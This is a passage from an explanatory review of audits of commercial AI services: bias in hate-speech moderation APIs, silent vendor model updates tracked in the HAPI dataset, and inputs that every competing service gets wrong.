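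Part of this difference comes from the cut-off score. Hartmann and colleagues also compare the services using AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC is 82.9% and Google's is 65.0%, where guessing would give 50%. A lower cut-off would therefore let Perspective catch many more hateful texts with a moderate increase in false flags, while Google's scores separate the two kinds of text poorly at any cut-off.

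The services did no better on the other two datasets. Every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless texts in HateXplain, a set of short posts in which any hate is explicit. The services missed between 22% and 55% of the hateful texts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which concentrates on implied stereotypes.

### The best service depends on the target

The next table gives the AUC, in per cent, for ToxiGen texts about eight groups. The researchers mixed each group's texts with an equal number from the whole dataset to make the results comparable across groups.

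| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian people | 80 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 85 |
| Black people | 68 | 66 | 66 | 87 | 75 |
| Disabled people | 80 | 41 | 68 | 93 | 82 |
| Jewish people | 77 | 49 | 64 | 86 | 81 |
| Latino people | 71 | 73 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
| Muslims | 75 | 50 | 61 | 85 | 86 |
| Women | 86 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 90 |

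OpenAI does best for six of the eight groups, and Perspective does best for Muslims and women. Google comes second for Latino people and last for disabled people, Jewish people and Muslims. Small differences mean little because some groups have few texts (202 for women, for instance). The kind of text matters at least as much as the group. On Civil Comments, Amazon and Perspective beat OpenAI for all eight groups, though Perspective may have had an advantage because Jigsaw, which develops it, published that dataset.

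Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's moderation service flagged 385, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues call this alarming and urge Google to recalibrate the service.

The auditors' method may have contributed to the false flags. Google's service scores each text for many categories, including "Religion & belief" and "Health". The auditors picked the categories that seemed to fit each dataset and used the highest score among them. If they counted "Religion & belief" and "Health", a harmless sentence about Judaism or disability would score high just for its subject. That would also explain why Google's score changed less than they expected when they replaced "Muslim" with "Christian" in a sentence, since both words concern religion. The paper doesn't say which categories the auditors finally used, and it reports that the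 false flags persisted across several configurations, so this explanation is only a possibility.

### Why the same service fails in both directions

Replacing one group's name with another's is a good way to find out whether the name itself raises the score. Hartmann and colleagues did this with 34 pairs of words. For one sentence, "Being ___ is fun", they print the average score of the five services, without the separate results:

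| Word in the blank | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Christian | 0.36 |
| Jewish | 0.40 |
| Muslim | 0.42 |
| straight | 0.25 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 |
| white | 0.33 |
| Latinx | 0.24 |
| Asian | 0.21 |

A website that flagged everything above 0.38 would hide the sentence about being Jewish or Muslim and keep the one about being Christian. In the larger test, the word "gay" raised scores the most, by an average of 0.24 compared with its counterpart. Jigsaw had found this kind of error years earlier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic in the company's early tests.

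The likely reason is that these words appear so often in hateful training texts. Among the HateXplain sentences the researchers used for word swaps, 97% of those naming Muslims were hateful, compared with 63% of those naming Asian people. A classifier trained on similar data could learn to treat the word "Muslim" itself as a sign of hate. It would then flag news reports, personal stories and replies objecting to hate because they use the word.

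The same reliance on group names also causes services to miss hateful text that doesn't contain them. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" also lowered the scores of hateful texts. A service can therefore fail the same group in two ways, by flagging harmless comments that name it and missing insults that don't.

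For other groups, the services mainly fail by missing hate against them. In most of the tests, words for Latino people got lower scores than "white" did. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training data contain too few examples of hate against Latino and Asian people.

A single accuracy figure can hide differences in the errors a service makes about each group. Suppose a service flags 30 of 100 harmless comments about Muslims and misses 10 of 100 hateful ones, while for comments about Asian people it flags 10 of 100 harmless ones and misses 30 of 100 hateful ones. It is 80% accurate for both groups, so the gap between their overall error rates is zero. But it wrongly flags three times as many harmless comments about Muslims as about Asian people, and misses three times as many hateful comments about Asian people as about Muslims.

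### Most comments are harmless

Test sets in which half the examples are hateful also make the services look more useful than they would be on a typical website. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, warns that a low false-flag rate on a balanced test can still mean that most flags are wrong when few messages are abusive.

Amazon's results on Civil Comments, the best in the audit, show how. Suppose that 100 of a website's 10,000 comments are hateful. With the failure rates in the table, the service would catch 92 of them and also flag about 740 of the 9,900 harmless comments. Only 11% of its flags would be right. A moderator who reads every flagged comment can correct this, but a website that deletes them automatically would remove eight harmless comments for each hateful one. Its accuracy would still be over 92%. (A service that flagged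 nothing would reach 99%.)

### Who decides what is hateful

The datasets' labels are open to dispute. Two of the researchers on *Lost in Moderation* read about 2,000 of the texts that the services had got wrong according to those labels. Depending on the service, they disagreed with the label, or were unsure about the text or the cause of the error, in 11% to 24% of false flags and 19% to 30% of misses. The published failure rates are therefore probably somewhat too high. But disputed labels affect all five services and can't explain a difference as large as the one between Google and Perspective.

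Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to label because the right label depends on who is speaking, and moderation services usually see only the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post, and they were asked to assume that the writer also belonged to the group.

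No system agreed well with the annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all the posts, and nearly every system scored below zero for the slur against Black people. WildGuard, a free moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use, but its makers designed it for conversations with chatbots rather than social media posts. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a post containing a reclaimed slur stays up depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which vendor the platform uses. The results for OpenAI's moderation service need caution because the paper describes it in one place as returning only category scores, and in another as following written instructions and explaining its answers.

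Better instructions helped some systems, but sometimes lowered scores for abusive language as well as harmless language. When the researchers added an instruction to ShieldGemma, a Google model, that reclaimed language is allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged harmless speech less often but risked missing more abuse.

### What remains of the audited services

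Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers Perspective's users no help in moving to another service. OpenAI still offers moderation, but Chance and Chang tested a newer model than the one in the 2024 audit.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* comes with Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will still be able to study some of the service's past behaviour. They won't be able to get scores for new sentences or for old ones with a word changed. The saved scores also can't represent the service's whole history, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

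## HAPI: the same inputs sent to the same services for three years

A vendor can replace the model behind a service at any time, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, and most audits cannot detect this because they test each service only once. To track such changes, Chen and colleagues sent the same photographs, recordings and texts to commercial services on two or three dates between March 2020 and May 2022, and published the individual answers as HAPI, short for "History of APIs". On many datasets, a large share of the answers changed but accuracy barely did.

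| Task | Services | Datasets | Collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising short spoken commands | Google, IBM, Microsoft | 4 | Spring 2020, 2021 and 2022 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Amazon, Baidu, Google | 4 | Spring 2020, 2021 and 2022 |
| Recognising the emotion on a face | Face++, Google, Microsoft | 4 | Spring 2020, 2021 and 2022 |
| Listing the objects in a photograph | Everypixel, Google, Microsoft | 3 | Autumn 2020, early 2022 |
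| Reading Chinese text in a photograph | Google, iFLYTEK, Tencent | 3 | Autumn 2020, early 2022 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | Amazon, Google, IBM | 3 | Autumn 2020, early 2022 |

Chen and colleagues report that HAPI contains 1,761,417 predictions. That is exactly three times the number of inputs in the first three tasks, so it seems to exclude the other three tasks. Counting each vendor's answer to each input on each date gives about 7 million.

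### Matching labels by hand

Vendors use different words for the same thing, so comparing their raw answers overstates how much they disagree. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, sent three sets of photographs to the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and compared each service's top label without matching synonyms. In every set, all three services gave the same top label for fewer than 5% of the photographs. For one picture the top labels were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon", which aren't synonyms but could all be correct.

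Chen and colleagues matched the labels by hand. For emotions, "happy" and "happiness" became one label, and "sad", "sadness" and "unhappiness" became another. They also dropped the label "night" from one set of photographs because none of the services used it.

This matching can create or hide disagreement. If one service labels a face "calm" and another labels it "neutral", they agree only if the researchers treat the two words as the same emotion. Otherwise, at least one service is wrong. But treating "annoyed" as "angry" would hide a real difference. The matching can also change the error gap between groups. If a service uses "calm" mostly for one group's faces, that group's error rate depends on how the researchers match the word.

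If a vendor renames its labels, its answers will seem to have changed unless the researchers update how they match labels. Cummaudo and colleagues saw two of their three services switch between capital and lower-case letters during the study, and had to convert every label to lower case before comparing labels from different dates.

Deciding which answers are correct involves similar choices. For Yelp restaurant reviews, Chen and colleagues counted three stars out of five as positive, so a service that labels a three-star review negative is marked wrong.

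### Measuring change

Prediction overlap is the share of inputs on which one service gives the same label at two dates:

prediction overlap = inputs with the same label at both dates / all inputs

Subtracting it from 1 gives the service's disagreement rate with its own earlier version. A high overlap does not mean that the answers are right. Baidu's service gave the same answers to 20,000 English Yelp reviews in all three years, an overlap of 100%, but its accuracy was 51.4%. Half of these reviews are positive, so guessing would have done nearly as well. (On Chinese reviews, Baidu was the most accurate of the three services.)

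Confidence movement is the average change in a service's confidence score, counting only the inputs whose label stayed the same. With q₁ and q₂ as the scores at the earlier and later dates,

confidence movement = average of (q₂ − q₁) over inputs with an unchanged label

A positive value means that the service has become more confident. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its reported figures follow this version.)

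HAPI's group disparity is the error gap, computed from accuracies. Chen and colleagues give partial credit for photographs with several correct labels. They divide the number of labels the service got right by the number of different labels in the service's list and the correct list combined. If the correct labels are "person", "sports ball" and "tennis racket", and the service returns "person", "sports ball" and "dog", it scores 2/4, or 50%.

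### Spoken digits

Two of the speech datasets contain recordings of people saying the digits 0 to 9. DIGIT has 2,000 recordings by speakers with American, French and German accents, and AMNIST has 30,000 covering 15 accents. The table gives the share of digits that each service recognised correctly.

| Dataset | Service | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIGIT | IBM | 74.7% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
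| DIGIT | Google | 30.1% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| DIGIT | Microsoft | 82.7% | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| AMNIST | IBM | 98.3% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| AMNIST | Google | 88.5% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| AMNIST | Microsoft | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

IBM's accuracy on DIGIT rose by 3.3 points from 2020 to 2021 (about 4, according to the paper's text), a net gain of 66 correct answers, while 412 of its answers (20.6%) changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the update fixed some mistakes and introduced others. But IBM may also have replaced some wrong digits with other wrong digits. Based on the published figures, the update could have introduced anywhere from no new mistakes to 173, in which case it fixed 239. By 2022 IBM's accuracy was slightly lower than in 2020.

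Google's accuracy rose by 24 points from 2020 to 2021, and its accuracy gap between accents widened over the period. In 2020 it had the lowest accuracy of the three services and also the smallest gap. The small gap hardly counts in its favour, because a service that gets most digits wrong for everyone has less room for a large one.

A wider gap also doesn't show that a service got worse for anyone. If its accuracy rises from 32% to 65% for one accent and from 28% to 40% for another, the gap grows from 4 to 25 points, although the service now works better for both groups. Stanford HAI's *A Consumer Reports for AI Services* (2023), an article based on interviews with the researchers, reports that some updates did make speech recognition worse for people with an accent while raising overall accuracy. Establishing that requires each group's accuracy at both dates.

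Microsoft's confidence scores rose by an average of 31.7 points from 2020 to 2021, while its accuracy fell slightly. If a developer accepts labels with scores above 90 and sends the rest to a human, a recording that scored 60 in 2020 might score about 92 a year later with the same label. A human would then no longer check it, even if the label was wrong.

Accuracy seems to depend heavily on the recordings. In 2020 Google recognised 30.1% of the digits in DIGIT but 88.5% of those in AMNIST. DIGIT's audio is sampled at 8 kHz and AMNIST's at 48 kHz, which may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues don't report how many people recorded the DIGIT set. If only one or two people represent each accent, the gap between accents could largely reflect their individual voices.

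### Updates that customers cannot see

Chen and colleagues found that performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Customers could not have guessed these changes from the price. Google charged $60 per 10,000 speech requests in all three years, whether its service recognised 30% of the DIGIT recordings or 54%.

Even a customer who tracks accuracy can miss a large change in a service's labels. Amazon's accuracy on 25,000 film reviews stayed between 78.0% and 79.1%, but on average 11.4% of its labels differed between two dates. Each review is labelled either positive or negative, so every changed label either fixes a mistake or adds one. Since accuracy barely moved, there must have been roughly 1,400 of each between two dates, on average. A film studio that follows its average rating would hardly notice these changes, but a critic might notice that a favourable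 review now counts as negative.

Cummaudo and colleagues' results make it unlikely that changed answers in image labelling came from random variation between identical requests. In 11 months of repeated requests, when a top label stayed the same, its confidence score moved by at most about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one of the three services changed its top label on 16% of the photographs in one set and 6% in another, and the developers who used it had no way to see that the service had changed.

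Cummaudo and colleagues propose that vendors offer dated versions. A developer who tested a service on 1 March could keep requesting the model from that date, and each answer would include an identifier for the model that produced it. Auditors could also state exactly which model had failed and test it again later.

Without such versions, customers have to keep testing the service themselves. Sending HAPI's largest speech dataset to Google once would have cost about $388 at 2022 prices. *Did the Model Change?* (2021), an earlier paper by three of the HAPI researchers, offers a cheaper method. It estimates how often a service gives each label for each correct answer, and uses the results so far to choose which inputs to send next. This needs up to 90% fewer requests than random sampling. The paper also found significant changes in 12 of 36 cases between 2020 and 2021.

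### Does a more accurate service have a smaller gap?

COCO is a set of 123,287 everyday photographs, in which the services had to find objects from 80 categories. Microsoft's service was the most accurate and also had the largest gap between photographs of men and photographs of women. From 2020 to 2022 its accuracy rose by about 10 points, and its gender gap grew too.

This gap reflects how well the service lists the objects in photographs of men and of women, while the one in Gender Shades reflects how often a service mistakes one for the other. Some of this gap could come from differences in the objects photographed with men and with women. If the men in COCO appear more often with large objects such as surfboards, and the women with small ones such as forks, a service that misses small objects will do worse on the photographs of women.

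In the facial-emotion data, by contrast, the more accurate services had smaller gaps between racial groups. The dataset, RAFDB, contains 15,339 faces, which Chen and colleagues grouped as Caucasian, African-American and Asian. Face++ was the least accurate service, at 61.2% in 2022, and had the largest gap. Microsoft was the most accurate, at 71.7%.

Neither pattern is good evidence of a general rule. If accuracy and gaps were unrelated, the most accurate of three services would have the largest gap a third of the time, and so would the least accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude only that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better fairness, and the data support this.

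Arithmetic also shows that high overall accuracy limits the gap between groups only loosely when groups are small, so a buyer has to measure the gap directly. A service with overall error rate e can err on at most e/s of the inputs from a group that supplies a share s of all inputs. IBM's error rate on AMNIST was 1.7% in 2020. If each of the 15 accents supplied an equal share of the recordings, IBM could have failed on up to 25.5% of the recordings with one accent.

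The COCO results also show how quickly a choice of vendor can go out of date. Everypixel's accuracy fell from 47% in 2020 to 27% in 2022, and Google overtook it despite gaining only about 1 point. Chen and colleagues think Everypixel probably began to drop labels with low confidence, some of which were correct. Its measured accuracy could also have fallen if it changed its vocabulary and the hand matching didn't keep up.

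Fewer than 30% of Everypixel's answers stayed the same, but this figure exaggerates how much the labels changed. Each answer is a list of labels, and prediction overlap counts the whole list as changed if any label differs. If a service returned five labels per photograph and each independently had a 95% chance of staying the same, only 77% of the lists would be unchanged. Prediction overlap is therefore hard to compare between tasks with one label and tasks with several.

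### Are the gaps "consistent over time"?

The gaps between groups persisted, but their sizes changed considerably. Chen and colleagues call the gaps "consistent over time", which is true only of their persistence. IBM's accent gap on AMNIST varied between 5 and 20 points. Microsoft's accuracy on the same recordings moved by no more than 0.3 points, yet its accent gap changed by more than 3 points. Google's accent gap on DIGIT and Microsoft's gender gap on COCO both grew.

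The racial gaps in RAFDB were steadier, but the services' accuracy on it also changed little. Microsoft's accuracy was 71.7% in all three years, and accuracy for the other two moved by less than 1 point. Gaps are likely to stay stable when a vendor hardly changes its model, so their stability here doesn't show that they would persist after a major update.

The accuracy of IBM's service on AMNIST fell by 7 points in 2021 and recovered by 2022. A customer who tested it only in 2020 and 2022 would have seen almost no difference, although the 2021 version made more than five times as many errors. The accent gap calls for some caution because it compares the best and worst of 15 groups, and a change in one small group can shift it a lot.

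### Limits of the record

HAPI covers three vendors per task, and only Google appears in all six tasks. Amazon's face analysis, which Raji and Buolamwini criticised, is missing, so HAPI can't show how it changed after 2020. Chen and colleagues report gaps between groups for only four of the 21 datasets, and none for intersectional subgroups.

All the datasets are public, so vendors may have trained on them. Chen and colleagues doubt this because many of the datasets' licences forbid commercial use, most services score well below the 90% or more typical of a model that has memorised its test data, and several services became less accurate. The second reason does not apply to AMNIST, on which all three speech services scored above 95% in 2022. The falling scores are better evidence, but only for the services whose scores fell. The speech recordings also contain almost no background noise, so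 error rates in a busy street or kitchen could be higher.

The published data also have some faults. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), which uses HAPI to study people whom several services fail, leaves out one speech dataset because some identifiers appear more than once, with different answers from the same vendor in the same period. Its researchers also could not retrieve any of Face++'s 2022 answers for AFNET, the largest set of faces, although the HAPI paper reports an accuracy of 64.1% for that year.

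### After 2022

Chen and colleagues planned to repeat the collection every six months. They did so once, in August 2022, for the three tasks with several labels per input. IBM's accuracy at finding names in one dataset had fallen from 50% in March to 45%. Google's service for reading Chinese text changed its answer for more than 80% of the images, though here too a single changed item counts as a new answer.

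Collection seems to have stopped after 2022. *HAPI Explorer* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) added a website for browsing the existing three years of data. In July 2025 the project's page still described only predictions from 2020 to 2022, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project's last code update as more than three years old. The researchers could have collected answers since then without publishing them, but no comparable public record of repeated requests to the same services appears to cover 2025 or 2026.

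The nearest substitute is Metzger and colleagues' comparison of speech recognition systems released from 2021 to 2025. Besides the accent gaps, they measured setbacks, cases in which a later system made more errors than an earlier one. On one set of sentences read aloud, the average setback was 14.4 points of word error rate for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.6 points for speakers of mainstream American English. Meta's MMS, built to cover many more languages, had an error rate 65 points higher on the Nkore-accented recordings than the system released before it, a version of Whisper.

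Setbacks were larger for the minority accent than for the standard one in all eight sets of recordings, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Part of the difference may come from picking the accent with the highest average error rate in each set, which favours accents with large setbacks. Most of the systems are models that anyone can download and keep, so the comparison shows the risk of switching to a newer system. With a prediction service, the vendor can switch customers without asking them.

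## People whom every service fails

Gender Shades left open whether IBM and Face++ had mislabelled the same women, because it published only totals for each group. HAPI lists every service's answer to every input, so researchers can check whether the services it covers fail on the same inputs. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues used it to count the inputs that three competing services all got wrong. On each of the eleven datasets they examined, they found more such inputs than they would expect if the services' errors were unrelated.

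### Ten people and three services

Suppose Services A, B and C each get two of ten people wrong. The failure matrices below, based on an example from Toups and colleagues, show two ways this can happen. A 1 marks a wrong answer and a 0 marks a right one.

| Person | Same victims: A | B | C | Different victims: A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
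| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every service has a 20% error rate in both cases, so an auditor who looks at one service at a time would see no difference. But when the services fail the same people, Persons 1 and 2 get three wrong answers each, which is systemic failure, and the other eight get none. When the services fail different people, six people get one wrong answer each and the other four get none.

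It is better for services to fail different people when each person can try several services and needs only one right answer. In the original example, the ten people are strong job candidates and three companies screen them. A first job offer is worth far more to a candidate than a second, and if the companies reject different candidates, all ten can find work. A developer can also send each input to all three services and take the majority answer. This would get all ten people right if the services failed different people, but would still fail Persons 1 and 2 if they all failed the same people.

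The order reverses if a single wrong answer does serious harm. Suppose three police forces use different face-matching systems, and a 1 means a system wrongly links someone to a crime. Two innocent people come under suspicion if the systems all err on the same people, and six if each system errs on different people.

### Observed and expected joint failures

If the services' errors were unrelated, the share of inputs that all three get wrong would be the product of their error rates. This is the independence baseline. In 2022 Microsoft got 21.7% of the spoken digits in DIGIT wrong, IBM 25.9% and Google 47.2%, which gives

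0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 0.027

The three services should therefore have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings, or about 53 of 2,000. They actually did so on 12.9%, or about 258. Here are the same figures for DIGIT and three other datasets:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | Expected joint failure | Observed joint failure | Observed / expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
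| Chinese food-delivery reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Emotions on faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

The ratio in the last column comes from *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022). They divide by the expected rate because inaccurate services will fail together more often even if their errors are unrelated. However, the ratio can mislead when services are very accurate. It is by far the highest for the spoken commands, where all three services fail on only one input in a hundred, and lowest for the faces, where all three fail on about one in seven.

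On average across the eleven datasets, the other two services both failed on about half of the inputs that the most accurate service got wrong. So when the best service gives a customer a wrong answer, there is roughly an even chance that at least one of the others would have given the right one.

Toups and colleagues also describe a "leader following" effect. The chance that all three services failed on an input rises by an average of 37 percentage points when the most accurate one is known to have failed, compared with about 16 points for the least accurate. This gap arises mostly because the most accurate service makes fewer errors, so joint failures are a larger share of its total. On DIGIT, the 258 joint failures make up 59% of Microsoft's 434 errors and 27% of Google's 944. The same ordering would appear if the errors were unrelated, so it doesn't show that weaker services copy the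 leader's mistakes.

Each row in HAPI is a recording, photograph or text, not a person, so these figures do not show how many people every service fails. All three services may get a speaker's "seven" wrong once but right on the second try. Finding people whom the services fail repeatedly would require grouping the recordings by speaker.

Some of the joint failures may also be due to errors in the reference labels. For example, HAPI labels some lukewarm three-star reviews positive, while all three services label them negative.

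### Updates rarely help the people no one else serves

Toups and colleagues next looked at every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. They checked how the other two services had done on the inputs that this service got wrong in the first year. On average, both of the others had also failed on 27% of these inputs, but among the inputs that the update fixed, that share was only 10%. The updates therefore mostly fixed errors that a customer could already have avoided by using another service.

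Amazon's service for judging reviews is the clearest example of a service improving without reducing the number of errors it shares with others. Its error rate on the 12,000 food-delivery reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points from 2020 to 2021. The update corrected errors on 78 reviews that Baidu and Google also got wrong, but it introduced errors on 78 others that they were already getting wrong, so the number of reviews that all three services got wrong did not change.

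According to the paper's introduction, none of Amazon's 303 improvements were on reviews the other services had failed on. The 303 is best read as a net count, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the 78 fixes. Those fixes were 11.6% of all the reviews the update corrected, so it must have corrected about 670 and introduced about 370 new errors, for a net gain of about 300.

The same pattern can appear even when a service does not improve, so it does not show that vendors neglect these inputs. Suppose that 15% of inputs are hard, and that each of three services gets 80% of the hard inputs and 5% of the rest wrong. One vendor then releases a new version with the same two error rates, but its errors within each group are unrelated to the old version's. The other two services both failed on 47% of the old version's errors, but on only 24% of the errors that the new version happens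 to fix. Inputs that every service gets wrong are mostly hard ones, so a new version is likely to get them wrong again.

Still, a more accurate service doesn't necessarily leave fewer people without an alternative. When services got worse, their new errors fell disproportionately on inputs that the other services already got wrong.

### Two models and two dermatologists

Toups and colleagues also analysed 656 photographs of skin lesions, because a missed skin cancer matters far more than a misjudged restaurant review. Two models and two dermatologists had each classified every lesion as malignant or benign, and a biopsy had established which it was. The photographs cover three groups of skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale: I and II, III and IV, and V and VI.

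For the darkest skin, both models were wrong together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and for the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The overlap between the two doctors' errors did not vary significantly with skin type.

An earlier study of the same photographs, however, had found that both the doctors and the models were least accurate on the darkest skin. The doctors' errors also overlapped a great deal. Both were wrong on 155 photographs, or 24%, and exactly one was wrong on 145. Their average error rate was therefore 35%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most 12% of the photographs. When one doctor was wrong, the other was also wrong about two times in three.

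If the three groups are similar in size, each has about 220 photographs. Chance would then rarely move the models' joint failure rate more than about 3 points from the baseline, so the 8.2-point difference is probably real, while the 1.5-point difference could easily be noise. But two models and two doctors are weak evidence about models and doctors in general. The models are ModelDerm, which outsiders can query online, and DeepDerm, which comes from academic research. Neither is one of the cloud vendors' services in HAPI.

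The overlap may also have a simple cause. If both models lean towards "benign", both will miss many of the same cancers. Toups and colleagues left a third model out of the main analysis partly because it called almost every lesion benign and would have created this kind of overlap. (Including it made the differences between skin types larger.)

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

A blurred photograph or a mumbled word can defeat three services that have nothing in common. The independence baseline ignores this, because it treats every input as equally difficult. To see how much difficulty could explain, Toups and colleagues fitted a model with two parameters. A share α of the inputs is hard, and each service's overall error rate f changes with difficulty as follows:

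error rate on hard inputs = (1 + Δ) × f

error rate on easy inputs = (1 − αΔ / (1 − α)) × f

The second formula keeps the service's overall error rate at f. Within each kind of input, the services' errors are unrelated.

If a fifth of the food-delivery reviews are hard (α = 0.2) and each service's error rate on them is nearly five times its average (Δ = 3.8), the three services would get 53%, 72% and 87% of the hard reviews wrong, and fewer than 1% of the easy ones. All three would fail together on 6.6% of the reviews, almost exactly the observed 6.5%. Difficulty alone can therefore account for the joint failures, but only if the reviews divide this sharply into hard and easy. Across the datasets, the best fits mostly put 20% to 30% of inputs in the hard group, with error rates two to five times the average. Toups and colleagues call these values "quite extreme".

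For the spoken digits, the model can produce a joint failure rate of at most 11.9%, slightly below the observed 12.9%. This is because Google already gets 47.2% of the digits wrong, so its error rate on hard recordings can be at most 2.1 times as high before it reaches 100%. The shortfall may only mean that difficulty doesn't multiply every service's error rate by the same factor.

Inputs that are hard for people explain some of the overlap in failures, though apparently not all of it. In FER+, another emotion dataset, ten people labelled each face. The services failed together more often on faces that the labellers disagreed about, but their joint failures exceeded the baseline even on faces that all ten labelled the same way. In the skin-lesion data, the models' joint failures matched the baseline on the 356 photographs that both doctors got right and exceeded it on the 155 that both got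 wrong.

### The verdict depends on the baseline

A more recent paper goes further. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that no one can say whether models agree "too much" without first deciding how much agreement to expect. They call a description of the expected agreement a null model. The independence baseline is a very simple one. Theirs comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams:

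probability that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Excess agreement is any correlation between two models' errors that remains after the formula accounts for ability and difficulty. On two large collections of language models' answers, accounting for difficulty removed much of the excess and turned some of it slightly negative.

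This does not prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. Jo and colleagues demonstrate the problem using 57 small models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty are random forests, which average many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed only the forests, they found almost no excess agreement, because the formula treated the people whom the forests got wrong as hard cases. When they added other types of model, some of which got these people right, the forests' shared errors became visible.

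A flexible enough null model can provably explain away any pattern of agreement. If it assigns each input a success probability of 1 for every model that got it right and 0 for every model that got it wrong, it reproduces the observed results exactly. An auditor therefore has to justify the choice of null model on grounds other than fit, and should check whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable ones.

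HAPI has only three services per dataset, far too few to separate hard inputs from flaws that the services share. The independence baseline shows convincingly that the errors overlap, but not why. Someone whom no service understands has the same problem whether the services share training data or the voice is hard to transcribe. The observed rate of 12.9% doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

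The cause matters for finding a remedy, and shared training data is a plausible cause. Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models either on the same examples or on separate samples from the same source. Each model had a different task, such as predicting from census records whether a person had a job or health insurance. The two approaches produced nearly identical error rates, but the models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often.

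Sharing a large pre-trained model had less consistent effects. In tests on celebrity photographs, models built on the same pre-trained image model had fewer joint failures, relative to the baseline, than models trained from scratch. Commercial vendors disclose too little about their training for anyone to run this comparison on their services.

The census experiment also shows why error rates by group can miss people whom every model fails. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures was close to 1 when the researchers computed it from the error rates of racial groups, but clearly higher when they followed individuals. The models were failing the same people within each group, and averaging over the group hid this.

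### Is it worse to fail the same people?

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) begins by claiming that a company that rejects a good applicant because of a poor algorithm has usually not wronged that applicant. The applicant's complaint amounts to saying that the company should have pursued its own interests more effectively, which companies don't owe applicants. Exceptions include racial discrimination and breaking a promise about how the company would choose.

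They argue that this changes when many companies use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. The same person may then lose access to most jobs or most loans. An exclusion that broad needs a justification, and an arbitrary algorithm has none. How serious the exclusion is depends on how complete it is and how important the thing it denies the person is. By this standard, being misunderstood by every voice assistant is a smaller wrong than being misjudged by every employer's interview software.

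Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people in a just society must be able to relate to each other as equals. Being shut out of all work prevents this in a way that being turned down for one job does not. Bommasani and colleagues add that exclusion from most opportunities may be harmful enough in some settings.

Creel and Hellman propose that companies choose at random among algorithms that are about equally good. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One algorithm finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every company uses the first, Juan never gets an interview. If each company picks one of the two at random and Juan applies to five, the chance that all five overlook him is 1 in 32.

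Randomising works less well for prediction services. Picking one of the three speech services at random for each digit would give an average error rate of 31.6%, compared with 21.7% for always using Microsoft. It also wouldn't help with the 12.9% of recordings that all three get wrong. Randomising helps only if the algorithms are about equally accurate and fail different people.

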